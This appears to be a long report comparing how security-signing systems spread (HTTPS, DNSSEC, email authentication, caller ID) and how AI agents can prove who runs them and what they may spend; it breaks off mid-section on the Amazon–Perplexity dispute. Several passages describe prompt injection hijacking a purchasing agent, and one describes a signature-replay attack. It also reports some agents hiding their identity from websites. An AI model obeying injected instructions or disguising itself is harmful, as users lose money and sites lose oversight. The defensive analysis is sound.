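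Most page loads nevertheless remained unencrypted for two decades. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser were encrypted in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, with little change since. Certificates had usually cost money and needed manual renewal. In late 2015, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that software could request and renew automatically. Browser makers also discouraged unencrypted sites. Chrome stopped giving them visitors' locations in 2016 and labelled them all "Not secure" in 2018. These changes came so close together that the adoption curve can't show how much each contributed.

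Browser makers delayed the strictest penalties until they would affect few sites. Since March 2025, Firefox has tried an encrypted connection first and fallen back to an unencrypted one if that fails. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) says that this does not stop an active attacker. Google scheduled a stronger measure for October 2026, in which Chrome asks the user for permission before first opening a public site without encryption. Thompson and colleagues write that high adoption of encryption made such a step possible. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

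Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses. Excluding them raises the encrypted share on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. A certificate authority cannot vouch for 192.168.0.1, because many local networks use that address and nobody owns it. RPKI avoids this problem because the registries record who holds each public address block.

### Signed domain names

DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system. A domain's holder, or more often a hosting company, signs the domain's records, and the registry for the domain's ending (such as .com) publishes a fingerprint of the signing key. The signatures can be checked by resolvers, the servers that look up names for users and are usually run by their internet provider. A resolver that checks signatures rejects forged answers for signed names but still accepts answers for unsigned ones.

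In DNSSEC, checking is well ahead of signing, whereas in routing signing is ahead. In 2025, after about 20 years, the rates were 36% for checking and 7% for signing with a published fingerprint, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) found that even among the top 1,000 domains, only 18% had signed. A few resolver operators can raise the checking rate quickly. When the Dutch carrier KPN switched on checking, 30–40% of the country's internet users gained protection at once, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*.

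With DNSSEC too, networks that check signatures can suffer for signers' mistakes. In January 2012, NASA mishandled a change of keys. The US provider Comcast's resolvers checked signatures, so customers using them could not reach nasa.gov, and some blamed Comcast. CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012) describes Comcast's workaround, which was to keep a list of domains with accidental faults and exempt them from the check.

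According to the same article, the Swedish registry offered a 2.5% discount to registrars, the companies that sell domain names, but it had almost no effect. When the registry doubled the discount to 5% for names signed by the end of the year, the number of signed names rose from 4,000 to 172,000.

SIDN, the Dutch registry, followed with an incentive of €0.20 a year for each signed name, about 6% of the €3.40 wholesale price given in *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019). According to *DNSSEC for .nl* (Henneke, 2019), SIDN began with an awareness campaign, then decided to pay a few large registrars to sign in bulk. It had expected about 457,000 signed names but had 1.28 million by the same date. The payments did not get telecom companies to check signatures, because those companies feared support calls and were "too big to care about our incentives".

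van Rijswijk-Deij (2018), in *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, compared domain endings with and without discounts in July 2017:

| Domain ending | Discount | Signed, all names | Signed, large operators | Signed, small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | yes | 52.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se | yes | 51.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| .com | no | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The discounts paid off only for operators with hundreds of thousands of names, and those operators account for nearly all of the difference. Three of them ran more than 80% of the signed Swedish names. In the Netherlands, only 8% of the signed names run by large operators met US guidance on replacing keys, compared with 39% of those run by small ones. SIDN deducted money for signing errors but did not require operators to replace their keys. Many large operators also signed their customers' .com names without getting the fingerprint published,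 so nobody could verify those signatures.

Norway's experience suggests temporary payments can have a lasting effect. Its registry offered a 10% discount for two years and a final bonus in December 2017, and SIDN reports that the share of signed domains held steady afterwards. Payments may also raise adoption only up to a point. The trade magazine Computable describes the Dutch share as stuck just below 58% for several years.

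Elsewhere, manual work remains an obstacle. *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), a report by the security committee (SSAC) of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, explains that domain holders must copy cryptographic key data between their name server operator and their registrar if these are different companies. A registrar that also runs the name servers can skip this step, which helps explain why discounts worked through registrars. Several national registries have automated the exchange, and the IETF published operating guidance for it in July 2026. But .com, which has 42% of the world's domain names, cannot use the automation until ICANN approves it.

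### Email authentication

Anyone can write a false sender address on an email, and three standards were designed to counter this. SPF lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM has the sending server sign each message. DMARC lets the domain tell recipients what to do with mail that passes neither check for the domain in the visible sender address. SPF and DKIM date from the mid-2000s and DMARC from 2012.

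The mail company that receives a message does the checking. A domain that adopts all three standards becomes harder to impersonate wherever mail companies check, even if other senders haven't adopted them. But for years, an honest sender that ignored the standards could usually still get its mail delivered.

Google and Yahoo changed this for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. They announced the new rules on 3 October 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 February 2024 (Slavin, *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate*). Google began rejecting some non-compliant mail that April and planned to enforce the DMARC requirement from June at the earliest, according to the timetable in Sophos' *Understanding Gmail and Yahoo DMARC requirements*.

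Senders reacted quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. It also cites Google's figures for the year, which show 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, a drop of 265 billion. If both numbers describe the same comparison, roughly 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Valimail sells email authentication, and Google was reporting on its own policy, but it is hard to attribute such a large drop in one year to anything other than that policy.

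However, the rules required little. A sender can comply with a DMARC policy of "none", which requests no action against forged mail. Slavin, whose company also sells authentication services, calls adoption shallow partly for this reason. Gmail can now identify more honest bulk senders, but many of the new records include no instruction for other mail companies to block impostors.

### Caller identification

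The United States required telephone companies by law to sign calls. Under the STIR/SHAKEN framework, the caller's phone company signs a token containing the calling number and one of three attestation levels. "A" means the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. "B" means it knows only the customer. "C" means it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the token. Unsigned calls still connect, although companies may use the missing signature when deciding which calls to block or label.

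The industry set up the framework and its governing body, STI-GA, in 2018 (STI-GA, 2026). In 2019, Congress required phone companies to adopt the framework. By May 2026, it had been in deployment for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026).

Signed calls often arrived without their signatures. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) cites statistics showing that companies signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls reached the recipient's network with a valid signature. Older telephone links cannot carry the token that contains the signature, so one such link on the route removes it. BGPsec signatures are also lost when one network on the route does not take part. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes an industry proposal to send tokens separately from calls, much as ROAs are distributed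 separately from routes.

The share of calls that arrive signed has since risen to 54.8%, the highest since the software company TransNexus began its monthly series in 2021, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The breakdown by level adds up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. Calls with an A were 33.8% of the total, up from 25.7% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). In the first half of 2026, the seven largest phone companies signed about 85% of the traffic they exchanged with other companies, and smaller ones signed about 20%, according to the analytics company TNS (2026).

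A signed call can still be unwanted. TNS found that 10–12% of calls that passed verification were probably nuisance calls or worse. A fraudster who rents a real number can correctly receive an A, because the signature covers only the right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. Phone companies also sign falsely, and TNS found an A on 17% of calls with confirmed false numbers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) reports that Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls with false numbers that carried an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

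The same FCC document cites an industry figure that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The rating is still informative, because in TransNexus' August data robocalls were 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% with a B and 7.8% with a C. But A is by far the most common level, so about 39% of signed robocalls had one. A recipient's phone company can use the rating to estimate risk, but would let through many robocalls if it trusted every A.

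Phone companies have little incentive to sign calls honestly, because the caller pays them and the recipient bears the harm. The governing body could revoke a company's right to sign, but the FCC reports that the body had never done so permanently on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The body had acted after FCC enforcement. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter standards for each level and more active policing of signers.

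### What separates fast from slow?

| | Web encryption | DNSSEC | Email authentication | US caller ID | RPKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Certificate authorities, for sites | Domain holders or their hosting companies | Sending domains | Caller's phone company | Address holders |
| Who checks | Browsers | Resolvers | Receiving mail companies | Recipient's phone company | Networks |
| Who gains first | Sites and their visitors | Users of resolvers that check | Domains that impostors imitate | People who receive calls | Holders, once others check |
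| Treatment of the unsigned | Warnings and lost features | Accepted | Bulk mail may be rejected | Connected, sometimes labelled or blocked | Accepted |
| Turning point | Free certificates and browser penalties, 2015–2018 | Discounts, in a few countries only | Google and Yahoo's rules, 2024 | Legal mandate, 2019 | Gradual rise from 2019 |
| Time taken | About 20 years to 30–45% of page loads, then 5 to 95–99% | About 20 years to 7% | Nearly 20 years from SPF to the rules | 8 years from framework to 54.8% | 12 years from standard to half of IPv4 routes |
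| Latest level | 95–99% of page loads | 7% signed, 36% checked (2025) | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail (2024) | 54.8% of calls arrive signed (August 2026) | 70.3% of prefixes (September 2026) |

The factor that best separates the systems that spread quickly from those that spread slowly is whether a gatekeeper penalises people who don't sign. Browser makers and the big mail companies penalised unsigned sites and mail, and the web and email then changed within a few years or even months. No comparable gatekeeper turns away unsigned domain names, routes or calls.

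Private gain explains the differences less well. Geoff Huston, writing for APNIC Labs, says common reasons why internet technologies fail include the lack of an early-adopter advantage, benefits that are shared rather than individual, and a need for near-universal adoption. Web encryption had none of these problems, yet most page loads went without it for 20 years. Its immediate benefit was evidently not enough while certificates were a nuisance to obtain.

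Automation removed that nuisance and probably made the browsers' penalties tolerable. There is less evidence that automation works alone. The registries that have automated DNSSEC are mostly in European countries with high signing rates, but some of them, including Sweden's, also paid for signatures. Legal requirements got signed caller ID to a majority of calls faster than RPKI reached a majority of routes. But old equipment still dropped the signatures, and the law required companies to sign calls without ensuring that they signed truthfully.

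Two objections weaken the case for gatekeepers. The first is that adoption can rise fast without any penalty. Swedish and Dutch registrars signed domain names in return for small payments, and Chinese carriers signed most of their country's address space within months. In each case, a few organizations could sign for many names or addresses, so a registry had few parties to persuade. In Norway, ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of signed names. The Dutch plateau suggests that the remaining holders are harder to reach this way.

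The other objection is that penalties are partly a result of adoption. Chrome's makers waited until encryption was nearly universal before planning to interrupt visits to unencrypted sites. Google and Yahoo gave four months' notice and applied their strictest rules to large email senders, which could most easily comply. Network operators still accept unsigned routes because so many remain. Gatekeepers seem able to finish a transition, or to speed one up among parties that are able to comply, but these cases don't show that they could have started one without existing adoption.

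### How much can five cases prove?

With five systems and at least four possible causes, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one cause. Web encryption, for example, had private gain, automation and gatekeepers together. Comparing .nl with .com comes closer to testing the effect of discounts, because both use the same technology and often the same hosting companies. But the Dutch government also promoted DNSSEC, and popular software began to support it, at about the time the discounts started.

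The five cases were also chosen by hand, and all of them reached large-scale use somewhere. A fairer sample would include more designs that nobody adopted, such as soBGP, and some of those might have failed despite having a willing gatekeeper.

The cases are also not independent. Google makes Chrome, runs Gmail and drops invalid routes, so its decisions are part of three of the five histories. SIDN copied its discount from Sweden. Web encryption also reduced the need for DNSSEC and RPKI, which may be one reason both spread slowly.

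The percentages also measure different things. Measuring by page loads gives most weight to popular sites, whereas counting domain names gives every domain equal weight, even abandoned ones. RPKI's share likewise looks higher when measured by traffic than by routes.

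## How can an AI agent prove who runs it and what it may do?

The systems compared above each prove one narrow fact, such as a caller's right to use a phone number. An AI agent may have to prove several. Suppose Alice asks an AI travel agent run by a company called TripCo to buy her a train ticket. The railway might want evidence for four claims:

1. TripCo runs the agent.
2. The request comes from a particular agent, or from one running copy of it (an instance).
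3. The agent acts for Alice, its principal.
4. Alice has allowed it to spend up to $200 on the ticket.

Any of these can be true while another is false. TripCo might run the agent even though Alice never asked it to buy anything. Or Alice might have authorized the purchase, but hidden instructions on a web page might since have taken over the instance spending her money. This attack is called prompt injection.

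Two instances of the same system can behave differently, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each instance, such as one user's chat session. The ID could link to the system's documentation, earlier incidents and the instance that created this one. If a fraudster's agent started many others to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The fraudster could avoid this by running the agents privately or using a service that issues no IDs. A recipient also has to make sure that a message with a genuine ID came from the instance the ID belongs to, and not from an attacker.

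How much proof a recipient needs depends on what the agent wants to do. A website with public pages mostly needs to know who operates the agent, so it can slow down or block an operator that sends too many requests. A business partner also needs to know whom the agent represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent that sends treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent could not verify the sender, an impostor could submit fraudulent claims. A payment firm needs the most evidence, because it may have to show later that the customer agreed to a particular purchase.

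| Recipient | Operator | Instance | Principal | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website with public pages | Yes | Seldom | No | No |
| Business partner | Yes | To trace faults | Yes, often a company | Yes |
| Payment firm | Yes | To investigate fraud | Yes | Yes, for the exact purchase |

Asking for more than this puts people's privacy at risk. A railway that learned Alice's name with every timetable search could build a profile of her. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) warns that the records auditors need can also be used to track people across services.

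### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth mainly addresses the first claim. Its current specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is an IETF working-group draft of 1 September by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Websites have so far recognised automated visitors by weaker evidence, namely the name a program sends with its requests and its IP address. Any program can copy another's name, and an IP address may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers.

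TripCo first generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website. Its agent then signs each request. In simplified form, a request for a timetable looks like this:

```
GET /timetable
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: tripco.example
Signature-Input: (host, signature-agent)
                 created=12:00  expires=12:05
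                 keyid=k1  tag=web-bot-auth
Signature: 9f3c...
```

The agent has signed the host, the Signature-Agent line and everything in Signature-Input. The key ID is a fingerprint computed from the public key. The railway then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the signature has the right tag and has not expired.
2. It fetches TripCo's directory over an encrypted connection, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key with the fingerprint k1.
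3. It reassembles the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If anybody has changed a signed part, the check fails.
4. It applies its own rules, such as a limit on how many requests TripCo may send.

The railway and TripCo need no earlier contact, because the request contains the location of the key. But the railway must store each key together with the domain that published it. If the railway searched its stored keys by fingerprint alone, an attacker could publish a key on a different domain, wait for the railway to store it, and then use it to sign a request that names TripCo. The railway would accept the request as TripCo's. TripCo could not detect this, because the railway would never fetch TripCo's directory.

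A successful check proves that the holder of a key published on tripco.example signed those parts of the request. If the railway already knows that TripCo owns the domain, this is good evidence for the first claim. The check doesn't show who is behind an unfamiliar domain, whether the agent is malicious or whether Alice consented to anything. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. A dishonest one can abandon its domain and start again with another.

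The signature in the example also covers very little of the request, so until 12:05 anyone who has seen it could attach it to a different request to rail.example, even an order for a ticket. The agent can prevent this by also signing the method (GET), the path and a digest of any content it sends, but the draft does not require it to. The railway would still accept an exact copy of the request unless it recorded the signatures it had already accepted. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

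If someone steals the private key, TripCo can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Websites will still accept the stolen key until their stored copies of the directory expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's sample directory. The draft defines no faster way to revoke a key. When a website cannot reach the directory, it must keep the keys it has stored, because otherwise a fault at TripCo would disable all its agents' signatures at once.

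### A token issued on a user's behalf

Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other standards. A request can carry two signatures, for example one from Alice's agent and one from a remote browser the agent uses. According to the draft, the two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act on its behalf.

The usual way to delegate access online is OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account at another without handing over a password. Alice logs in to the railway's authorization server, reads what TripCo's agent is asking for, and approves it. The server then issues the agent a signed access token:

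```
issuer:  login.rail.example
subject: alice
actor:   tripco-travel-agent
scope:   search, book
limit:   $200
expires: Friday 18:00
```

The agent presents this token with each request. The railway checks the server's signature and the expiry time, then compares the request with the token's scope and spending limit. OAuth has no standard field for a spending limit, so the railway would have to define one.

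*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies the OAuth extension that provides the separate actor field. The extension also permits impersonation, in which the token names only Alice. If the agent then buys the wrong ticket, nobody can tell from the railway's records whether Alice or the agent made the mistake. Agents that operate a web browser through Alice's own login cause the same problem without any token.

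South and colleagues proposed that the user sign the delegation too. In their design, one token identifies Alice and another identifies the agent. Alice signs a third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it. Services could verify all three tokens through the identity provider Alice already uses to log in. This would cover the last three claims if services trust that provider.

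Somebody still has to turn Alice's wishes into exact limits that a server can enforce. People find it easiest to give instructions in ordinary language, but an instruction such as "don't reveal sensitive data" is too vague to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then corrects and approves. For example, if a user allowed an agent to edit a project's files but not its financial folders, the model would list the permitted and forbidden folders.

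Asking Alice to approve every step would be more precise, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. As a compromise, Alice could approve routine actions in advance and have the agent ask about exceptions. If the only suitable ticket cost $210, the agent could send a request to Alice's phone using an existing standard called CIBA and continue with other work while it waited.

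### Two agents and a shrinking budget

Now suppose TripCo's agent hires a booking agent, run by another company called SeatCo, to buy the ticket. It should pass on only the authority that SeatCo's agent needs. Let a grant consist of a set of permitted actions S, a spending limit b and an expiry time t. A second grant is no wider than the first if

S₂ ⊆ S₁, b₂ ≤ b₁ and t₂ ≤ t₁.

| | Alice to TripCo's agent | TripCo's agent to SeatCo's agent | A grant the railway must reject |
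|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | search, book | book | book, cancel |
| Limit | $200 | $150 | $250 |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 | Thursday 12:00 | Sunday 12:00 |

One way to enforce this is for each grant to name the recipient's public key and carry the giver's signature. The railway checks Alice's signature on the grant to TripCo's agent. It then checks that the key named in that grant signed the second grant, and that the second allows nothing the first doesn't. Finally, it checks that SeatCo's agent signed the order with its own key and that the order is within the second grant's limits. A $140 ticket passes, but a $180 ticket fails, even though Alice would have allowed TripCo's agent to buy it directly.

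Narrowing each grant does not limit total spending. TripCo's agent could hire three booking agents and give each a limit of $150, letting them spend $450 in total. The railway can prevent this if it keeps a running total for Alice's original grant, but if the agents buy from three different companies, no company sees the whole amount. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's past actions and budget so it can reject forbidden combinations. To apply this across several sellers, someone would have to keep a shared record for all of them.

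OAuth's token exchange can narrow authority through a central server. TripCo's agent would ask the server for a weaker token for SeatCo's agent. The server can enforce one policy and refuse to issue more tokens once Alice withdraws her consent, but the agents have to contact it at every step. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) instead proposes tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting anyone. Each token lists which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Any holder can make a more restricted version but cannot remove a restriction, and a recipient needs only the original issuer's public key to check this.

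The second approach makes it harder to withdraw authority. If Alice cancels her grant to TripCo's agent, SeatCo's agent still has a token that looks valid, and the railway may not have heard about the cancellation. South describes a standard for sending such notices between services and suggests limiting tokens to a fixed number of uses, so that a late notice does less harm. But if SeatCo's agent also works for Bob, Alice's cancellation should not end the authority that came from him. The survey describes a system, VERA, that keeps an agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

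OAuth tokens can already name several agents in a row, with TripCo's agent nested inside the entry for SeatCo's. But *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, points out that the recipient bases its decision only on the most recent agent and the token's main fields. The earlier names are a history for auditors. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) adds that the list doesn't record the limits at each step, and that the server writes it without signed confirmation from the agent that delegated. The railway could therefore learn that TripCo's agent was involved but couldn't check that it had authorized a $150 purchase.

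### From one company to several

Delegation is much easier inside one company. Its agents and tools can all trust the same identity provider, and the same administrators decide what each permission means and can switch off an agent everywhere. South considers existing standards adequate here as long as the user is present while the agent works. Delegation gets harder when agents cross company boundaries, keep working for days or serve several people at once. In one example, a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat and reveals salaries that only the director may see. OAuth lets the agent read them because it was designed for agents that act for one person. No popular protocol limits an agent to what everyone in the group may see.

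The ticket purchase involves three companies. The railway may have no reason to trust a token from TripCo's identity provider. The companies may also disagree about what a permission covers. If TripCo uses "book" for refundable tickets only and SeatCo uses it for any ticket, the second grant is wider than the first, although both contain the same word. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that without a shared vocabulary, software cannot reliably detect that a step has widened the agent's authority. They found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace the authority back to the person who first gave it.

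Companies can solve part of this by agreement. The railway could accept TripCo's tokens and exchange them for its own, which would still name both Alice and the agent. But if every pair of companies needed its own agreement, 100 companies would need 4,950 of them. Agents may also find a new supplier mid-task, when nobody has time to negotiate an agreement.

Several authors are therefore trying to define what strangers would need. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out requirements for companies that share no operator, computing environment or specific agreement. *Layered Delegation Mapping* (2026) compares two proposed solutions with those requirements and concludes that they solve different parts of the problem: one proves that each agent passed on authority correctly, and the other proves that an accountable human authorized the action.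 The railway needs both proofs, because TripCo could pass SeatCo a correctly narrowed grant that Alice never authorized. These documents are early proposals, and several others compete with them.

### Where trust begins

Every signature check ends at a key or organization that the recipient has decided to trust without further proof. The competing designs differ most clearly in this root of trust.

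| Design | What it mainly proves | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Control of a key published on a domain | Domain names and website certificates |
| OAuth token | A user's grant to an agent | The authorization server |
| Signed A2A agent card | That nobody has altered the agent's description | The publisher's key |
| SPIFFE workload identity | Which program is running | The company that controls the computers |
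| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Whatever the issuer of the credential has checked | The issuer |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | Which registered company is involved | A global foundation and its approved issuers |
| Agent Name Service | Which key belongs to a named agent | The name registry and certificate authorities |
| Signed payment mandate | What a user agreed to buy | The user's key and whoever vouches for it |

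Agent cards, part of Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, are the easiest to issue and offer the least assurance. An operator publishes a card with its agent's name, address and skills, and may sign it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody else vouches for the contents, so a dishonest operator can sign a false description.

SPIFFE, a system for identifying programs inside a company's infrastructure, checks more about a program, such as which software image it was started from and which cloud account it runs in, before giving it a short-lived certificate. This is strong evidence within SeatCo, but the railway cannot inspect SeatCo's computers, so it would have to trust SeatCo's checks.

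Decentralised identifiers do not rely on any one company to issue names. The agent's operator creates an identifier from a public key and proves control of it with the private key. Anybody can create as many as they like, so an identifier alone reveals almost nothing about its owner. Evidence about the owner comes from verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, prefer such identifiers for agents because operators can copy and delete agents too quickly for a central registrar to keep up. But the railway still has to decide which issuers to trust.

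A company can prove its identity with a verifiable legal entity identifier. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation approves issuers, which check a company's registration and sign a credential for it. The company can then sign credentials for people who represent it, and could do the same for its agents. For a business partner that may have to sue, these credentials are better evidence of who runs an agent than a domain name. The Agent Name Service has the more modest purpose of letting agents look up another agent's address and certificate by name, in a directory modelled on the domain name system.

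Payment mandates are the only design in the table built around a particular purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South described it in 2025, Alice first signs an "intent mandate" that records her instructions, such as a train to Lyon for under $200. When the agent finds a ticket, she signs a "cart mandate" for that exact ticket and price. If she has authorized the agent to buy without asking again, it can create the cart mandate itself, but only for a purchase that exactly meets her conditions. If Alice disputes the charge, a payment firm can compare the two mandates. The firm also needs to know that the signing key is Alice's, so mandates do not replace the other designs.

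Companies can combine several of these. TripCo could use a legal entity credential to prove which company it is, Web Bot Auth to sign its requests, and a mandate to prove Alice's consent. With each addition, the railway must trust another root and check another system. Each also adds to the burden on people who run agents on their own computers and have no company to vouch for them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a free automated service for these users, modelled on Let's Encrypt. They recommend requiring IDs only where agents can do serious harm, such as in large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs use other services.

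None of the designs can prove that the agent will do what Alice wants. An agent with perfect credentials can misunderstand her or follow hidden instructions on a web page (prompt injection). Some researchers would include a fingerprint of the AI model in the agent's identity, which could reveal that somebody had replaced the model. Ramil and colleagues object that an attacker who controlled the issuer could certify the replacement, and they propose monitoring the agent's behaviour as well. A fingerprint also would not reveal prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged.

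South and colleagues therefore put most weight on fixed limits that ordinary software enforces. If hidden instructions persuade TripCo's agent to order a $900 ticket, the railway can refuse because Alice's grant allows at most $200, without working out why the agent asked. The same check would let through a $190 ticket to the wrong city unless the grant also named the destination.

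## Who signs and who checks agent traffic so far, and why?

Web Bot Auth has the best-documented use of any design for identifying agents to strangers. OpenAI and Google sign some of their agents' requests with it, and several companies that protect websites can check the signatures. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published what share of its agent traffic is signed.

### The signers

OpenAI was signing requests from ChatGPT agent, which operates its own web browser, by August 2025. That month the software developer Simon Willison inspected one of these requests and found a signature in the name of chatgpt.com. The signature covered the site's name and the request's method and path, which is more than the current draft requires. It expired after an hour and contained a nonce, a one-time value that helps a site detect copied requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* now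 describes the same system for a newer product and lists signature headers that each request includes.

Google has been more cautious. According to its *Changelog*, it added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for checking the agent's signatures on 4 May. Google signs only some of the agent's requests, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. The page advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and the names that bots give, because sites have spent decades building systems and policies around them.

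The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 agents published in February 2026, found only one, ChatGPT agent, that signed its browser requests.

| Company | Agent | How it identifies itself to websites | Published share of signed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Signs its requests | None for OpenAI's agents as a whole |
| Google | Google-Agent | Signs some requests, gives its name | None |
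| Anthropic | Claude-User | Gives its name | None |
| Amazon | Customers' agents on its cloud browser service | Can sign if the customer chooses | None |
| Perplexity | Comet's Assistant | Gave Chrome's name, according to Amazon | – |
| Meta | Muse | Does not identify itself, according to Amazon | – |

According to their documentation, OpenAI and Google sign requests from agents that run on company servers, where the operator can keep its private key secret. Signing is harder for an agent in a browser on the user's computer. If every copy of the browser contained the operator's key, somebody would soon extract it. The operator could instead sign each request on its servers, but the browser would have to wait for the signature.

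A reliable figure for the whole web would also be hard to produce. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* charts that agent's requests over time, but data on one agent isn't enough to calculate what share of all agents sign. Researchers would also have to count unsigned agents, including those that look like people using Chrome. If websites got better at detecting such agents, the measured share of signed traffic would fall even if no operator changed its behaviour.

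### The checkers

A website can check signatures itself or leave the job to the company that delivers and protects its pages. The ticket seller SeatGeek built a check into its own gateway, the software that receives requests before its website does. Its engineers warn that several easy mistakes make a genuine signature fail, such as including search terms in the signed path or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. They found their errors by running real ChatGPT agent requests through Cloudflare's open-source checker and comparing the text it reconstructed with the text from their own.

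Most sites are unlikely to check signatures themselves. Google says that major bot-detection and content delivery services support Web Bot Auth, and the blog post *web-bot-auth* names Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Vercel. Akamai, another large delivery company, also supports it. Meunier and Major point out that a company checking for many sites can store an operator's keys once and use them for all its customers. A few companies can therefore make checking available to much of the web, although each site still decides what to do with the result.

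Signing mainly helps sites recognise an agent. Cloudflare lists ChatGPT agent as verified, and OpenAI asks sites to put its signed browser on their lists of permitted visitors so that their defences do not block it by mistake. The signature does not oblige a site to admit the agent. Meunier and Major expect sites to keep using IP addresses, reputation and other methods during the transition, so an unsigned agent does not automatically lose anything. They advise sites that cannot verify a signature to treat the request as if it were unsigned.

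Verification also does not mean that an agent is safe. *ChatGPT Agent*, a profile by the bot-detection vendor HUMAN Security, calls the agent "high-trust" because of its signatures, but also warns that it is vulnerable to prompt injection and can act with the privileges of a logged-in user.

Google suggests that, for speed, a site may answer a request before checking the signature, then penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. This is reasonable for a public page but less useful for a shop that ships an order before the check, because a later penalty doesn't undo the shipment.

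### The case for and against signing

Operators sign so that sites will not mistake their agents for abusive bots or impostors. But a signature also lets a site reliably refuse the agent or charge for access. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service, announced in July 2025, relies on signatures to identify which company to bill.

A simple calculation shows when signing pays. Suppose that a share b of websites block unsigned bots whenever they detect them, and that they detect a given agent with probability d. A share r of websites refuse the agent once they know who runs it. An unsigned agent then loses access to d·b of the sites and a signed one loses r, so signing pays if

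r < d·b.

With the invented values b = 60% and r = 20%, the result depends on detection:

| Chance of detection | Sites lost without signing | Sites lost with signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% | Stay unsigned |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | Sign |
| 90% | 54% | 20% | Sign |

Signing becomes worthwhile for operators once the detection rate exceeds one third. Operators therefore have more reason to sign as bot detection improves, but more reason to hide if sites refuse the agents they recognise. The calculation treats all sites as equally valuable, although a shopping agent loses far more if it cannot use Amazon than if it cannot use a typical site.

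Even before anyone signed requests, a bot that gave its name made itself easier to exclude. In August 2025 Amazon restricted bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. It did so in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages bots may visit but cannot block them from the rest. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for fetching pages at a user's request obey such files, whereas Google-Agent ignores them. A site that wants to exclude Google-Agent has to use real access controls, and a signature would let those controls identify which requests to block.

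### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity dispute whether a shopping agent may avoid identifying itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When the user asks Comet's Assistant to find a product, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser itself contacts Amazon, using the user's login.

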